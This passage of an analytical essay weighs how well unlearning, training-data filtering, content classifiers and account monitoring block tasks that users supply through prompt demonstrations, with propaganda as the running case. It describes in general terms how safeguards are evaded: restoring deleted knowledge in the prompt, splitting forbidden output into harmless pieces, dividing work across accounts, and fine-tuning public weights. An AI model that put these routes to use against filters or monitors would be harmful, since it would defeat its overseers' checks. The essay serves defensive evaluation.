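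Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations reinforce a role but distract a model from a task, though the evidence for distraction is much stronger. Across the five models, harmless exchanges lowered safety under the task instruction by an average of 6.6 points but raised it under the role instruction by only 0.1. They report an average gain of 2 points for the role instruction, excluding the reasoning model, although their average for the task instruction includes it. The other four changes in the table average only 1.4. Across all four test collections, the average effect under the role instruction was slightly negative.

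They argue that added examples draw attention away from the task instruction, but the role instruction is in the same position and should lose attention too. They tested only one wording of each instruction, so the difference may come from the wording. For instance, the role instruction also told the model to refuse "politely but firmly".

The 21-point fall still matters to an owner who limits an assistant's tasks with a system instruction, since three harmless exchanges were enough to cause it. The owner supplied those examples, as in Lei and colleagues' assistants, and can leave them out. But a user's demonstrations come after the instruction, the user chooses how many to include, and they can show exactly the task that the instruction forbids.

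## Do deleting knowledge and filtering text still work when the prompt supplies the task?

When a system instruction forbids a task and a user's demonstrations show it, the model receives conflicting signals. An owner could avoid that conflict by removing the knowledge the task needs, either from the finished model or from its training text. The owner could also leave the model unchanged and check its output.

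Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. It began as a privacy measure for people who wanted their data removed from a model. Researchers later proposed using it against dangerous abilities, on the theory that nobody can misuse knowledge the model doesn't have. In *UnUnlearning*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this isn't enough, because users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

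### Tigers and zebras

Their example is a model that knows six basic features and three animals defined by them.

| Animal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cat | has ears, eyes and a tail |
| Tiger | is a cat, and is big and striped |
| Zebra | is big and striped, and gallops |

Suppose a model's owner forbids all discussion of tigers and deletes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. A user can now explain in the prompt that some animal is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again, under any name. To prevent this, the owner would have to delete "striped" as well, which would damage the model's concept of a zebra.

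Write $M$ for the original model, $\hat{M}$ for the model after the deletion, $q$ for a question about the deleted concept and $c$ for the explanation that the user adds. The claim is that

$$\hat{M}(c+q)\approx M(q)$$

A better deletion method would not help. At best, deletion produces a model identical to one trained without data about tigers, and that model could also learn about them from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that model owners will need content filters no matter what they delete.

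The argument against deletion and filtering is strong for tasks that combine ordinary abilities. Writing propaganda takes fluent prose, emotive language, some knowledge of the news and the ability to argue for a position. Editorials and charity appeals require the same abilities, so a model's owner can't delete them without also harming those uses. Even if the model had never seen a propaganda article in training, three examples in a prompt would show it how to combine these abilities.

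Restoring deleted knowledge through the prompt is harder when the facts are long and specialised. A few words can define a tiger, but no short definition can replace a technical procedure with a hundred exact details. The user would have to find those details and put them in the prompt, and someone who already has them needs the model less.

### Putting the knowledge back

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiment, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly the ideal case it describes in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out biology text that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. A milder version passed some of the flagged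 documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability. On questions about the biology that had been filtered out, they did no better than guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately.

O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, as Shumailov and colleagues would have predicted. But the abstract contained the answer, so the test shows only that a model can use a fact it never learned, which is easier than rebuilding a whole skill from a description.

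They also tried putting 16 other questions and answers before the real question, which is closer to in-context learning as Si and colleagues define it. In this test, the filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered one, but more than models trained with Circuit Breakers, which disrupt a model's internal representations of a topic. Combining filtering with Circuit Breakers worked well against these prompts, and also kept models from answering correctly when the abstract was in the prompt. A block on in-context tasks needs to interfere with the topic wherever the facts come from, as Circuit Breakers do, because filtering only keeps facts out of the weights.

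In the DeepMind argument, Shumailov and colleagues assume that if users can get around perfect unlearning, imperfect unlearning can only be worse. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) casts doubt on this assumption. It found that leading unlearning methods often stop a model from using the deleted information even when the prompt states the correct answer. The paper treats this as a fault and offers modified methods that avoid it, since people who paste in a document normally want the model to read it. A model owner who wants to block a subject might prefer methods with this fault. Crude methods suppress a subject instead of cleanly removing it, and the suppression can extend to information in the prompt.

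### Five demonstrations that restored nothing

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether demonstrations bring back deleted material. They used Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, and a set of research abstracts and computer code. They made 100 deletion requests in a row, each time training the model to predict the chosen texts badly. Then they put five examples from the deleted set before the test inputs.

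| Yi-6B | Accuracy on the deleted texts |
|---|---|
| Before deletion | 78.90% |
| After deletion | 0.00% |
| After deletion, with five demonstrations | 0.01% |
| After deletion and brief retraining on the deleted texts | 78.21% |

The demonstrations had no effect, but this is weak evidence for unlearning because the deletion had probably wrecked the model. At a slightly gentler training setting, its accuracy on texts it was supposed to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 39.6% to zero. A model that damaged can't do much with any prompt and couldn't be sold as a product.

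The test also differs from the tiger example, in which the definition supplies exactly what the model lacks. A few samples of deleted text may not contain what is missing from the next one. A fairer test would give an explanation as well as examples to a model that has lost one skill and kept the rest. Other evidence is less favourable to unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the prompt recovered some supposedly deleted knowledge.

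### Could an owner filter propaganda out of the training data?

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works equally well for everything. They discuss two studies in which models trained on data stripped of toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. The explanation suggested in those studies is that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this holds for general tendencies, such as toxicity, but not for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents.

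Propaganda looks much more like a tendency than a body of knowledge. A list of technical terms can identify most documents on dangerous viruses, but no such list works for propaganda because it shares its vocabulary with ordinary news and politics. A strict filter would remove speeches, editorials and much of the historical record. It would also make the model worse at recognising propaganda, a task that teachers, journalists and moderators might want help with.

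Filtering also has to happen before training, so each new request would mean rebuilding the model, which Si and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Checking the answer instead of the request

A content filter is a separate check that blocks disallowed prompts or outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built filters for its Claude models to stop people from getting help with weapons. Anthropic started with written rules on what to permit and forbid. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining school chemistry and forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals.

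A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and reworded these for variety, and fine-tuned other language models to tell the two kinds apart. To cover a new subject, an owner changes the rules and generates new examples. The filter leaves the main model unchanged, so it can't damage the answers it lets through, unlike an adapter that blocks one task and weakens another.

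Anthropic's first system had one filter for the prompt and another for the answer. The output filter works while the model is writing. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(y,p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ tokens, $y$ is 1 if the full answer of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 if not, and $\ell$ penalises estimates far from $y$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because the sum includes every position, the filter learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening.

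An output filter of this kind doesn't depend on how the user specified the task. If a model writes the same article in response to a plain request or three examples, the filter receives the same text and returns the same result. Sharma and colleagues say their output filter helps against prompts with very many examples, among other things.

An output filter can block a task only if the output reveals what the task was. When a user has a model label the sentiment of a political group's tweets, the output is a word like "negative", which the model would also give for a bad film review. A filter against translation has a similar problem, since a paragraph of German might be a translation or a reply to a German question. For such tasks, the filter must also check the prompt.

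In work on weapons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic also found that some harmful answers look innocent unless the filter sees the request too (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). They switched to a filter that reads the two together. A similar filter for propaganda would use the demonstrations in the prompt as evidence. A paragraph criticising Ukraine is not evidence of propaganda by itself, but it is more suspicious when it follows three articles from a documented Russian campaign. However, a researcher studying the campaign might paste in the same articles.

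### What filters cost

The first version of Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Checking the prompt and answer together caught more but cost about 50% more than the earlier design.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by using two stages. A small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. If the small classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the large one costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

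$$c_1+q\,c_2$$

In one version, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed about 10% of the traffic to it. The combined cost was therefore $0.33c_2+0.10c_2=0.43c_2$, where $c_2$ is the cost of using the large classifier for everything. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a check by the large classifier.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads internal representations Claude already computes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation and a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries, measured over a month of real use. The earlier refusal rate was 0.38%.

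An owner shouldn't expect a propaganda filter to do as well as a chemical weapons filter. Few ordinary conversations involve anything close to chemical weapons, so a filter for them can misjudge many borderline cases and still refuse almost nobody. Political writing is common, and honest and dishonest versions overlap. Suppose that 2% of a million requests are for honest political writing and a filter wrongly stops 5% of those. It would refuse 1,000 requests, which is only 0.1% of the total. Because the overall rate would hide the problem, the owner would need to measure false refusals among political requests separately.

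Better training examples could help. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter with downloadable weights, was trained on data that pairs each category of harmful content with harmless examples close to the boundary. A propaganda filter would need pairs such as an article from a fake think tank and a columnist's article on the same subject, but these pairs cannot help when the two articles have the same wording.

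### When every piece is harmless

Filters normally judge one text or one conversation at a time. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that this leaves a gap no filter can close. Let $P$ be the set of permitted texts. A forbidden text $w$ can be a combination of permitted ones:

$$w=S(e_1,\dots,e_n),\qquad e_i\in P \text{ for every } i,\qquad w\notin P$$

Here $S$ is the way the pieces fit together. For example, each function in a malicious program may be harmless by itself. If the functions appear in separate conversations, a filter that allows all of them has classified each one correctly, so making it more accurate wouldn't help.

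Glukhov and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a permitted way. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, although checking what programs do is also hard in practice.

The argument about pieces has a limit, which its proponents also acknowledge. Any filter must allow single letters, and every forbidden text consists of letters, but a user who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. The gap therefore matters only when the user knows how to combine the pieces but can't easily produce them without the model.

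Defenders of filters can argue that imperfect filters are still useful if they make misuse harder. Glukhov and colleagues accept that filters make evasion harder. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version of its system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. One success is too few to show that the newer system has a lower rate, but weaknesses took a lot of work to find in both. Evasion can also make the answers worse. In Anthropic's tests, a model's accuracy on advanced science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%, a serious loss for somebody who needs a long series of correct technical answers.

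The reply is much weaker for propaganda, because assembling a campaign takes no expertise. The operator only has to publish posts and articles under different names. A text filter may not catch them either, because the text of a post doesn't show that its author is invented or that one office produced them all.

### What monitoring accounts adds

Glukhov and colleagues want companies to treat the problem as one of computer security, where engineers often use measures such as access controls (limits on who can do what) and user monitoring to manage weaknesses they can't remove. A company that monitors accounts can review everything an account has asked for, including requests that passed every filter.

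Weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a covert campaign, and that each request on a suspicious account is 1.2 times as likely to come from a campaign as from an honest user. If $O_0$ is the initial odds that the account belongs to a campaign, the odds after $n$ such requests are

$$O_n=O_0\times 1.2^{\,n}$$

The probability is still only about 0.01% after one request, far too low to justify a refusal, but it reaches about 48% after 50 requests, which is high enough for somebody to take a look.

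The calculation treats each request as new evidence, which overstates how much repeated requests reveal. The press officer of a real charity may also ask for 50 posts with the same message, so the fiftieth request adds little evidence to the first ten. Signs of deception are more useful than volume. Examples include requests for one opinion in the voices of 30 invented citizens, or for reports to a supervisor on how the fake accounts are performing. OpenAI's investigators caught operators partly through material like this, which no propaganda filter would have flagged.

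Filters and monitoring can work together. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists review as an alternative to blocking. A company could let a doubtful political paragraph through and record the flag against the account, so that honest writers still get their text and anyone misusing the model isn't alerted to the flag.

Operators can evade monitoring by dividing the work among several accounts or companies. Monitoring also requires the company to keep and examine what people write about politics. In a country that punishes criticism of its leaders, records of who asked for help with a protest leaflet would be dangerous, and a government might demand them.

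### When the weights are public

Most of these measures are designed for models that people use through the owner's service. The table shows what happens to each measure when people download the weights and run private copies.

| Measure | What happens on a private copy |
|---|---|
| System instruction | The user can leave it out |
| Blocking adapter | The user can leave it off |
| Content filter | It runs only if the user installs it |
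| Account monitoring | There is no account to monitor |
| Refusal training, unlearning and Circuit Breakers | They stay in the weights, but further training can undo them |
| Filtered training data | The gap lasts longest, but a prompt can fill it |

Safeguards added after pretraining are highly vulnerable to further training. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, retraining on the deleted texts restored nearly all the lost accuracy, and even training on the same amount of unrelated text brought accuracy back to 66%. O'Brien and colleagues found that Circuit Breakers soon stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A business that fine-tunes a public model on its own documents could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident.

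Filtering the training data held up much better. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers think the obstacle to such training is more likely to be finding good material than computing power. They don't regard 10,000 steps as a large amount of computing, but the documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. None of the models resisted further training combined with a prompt that supplied the missing facts.

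Past propaganda campaigns published their articles for everyone to read, so difficulty finding examples won't stop someone from producing more. If a few of those articles in the prompt are enough for a model that already writes well to imitate them, the user doesn't need to retrain it.

An owner's most effective measure is therefore choosing whether to publish the weights. Publishing can't be reversed, because nobody can recall the copies. A company that hosts a public model for customers can still add filters and watch accounts on its own service. When people run private copies, the remaining chance to intervene is after the text appears online, where social networks can look for the fake accounts that post it.
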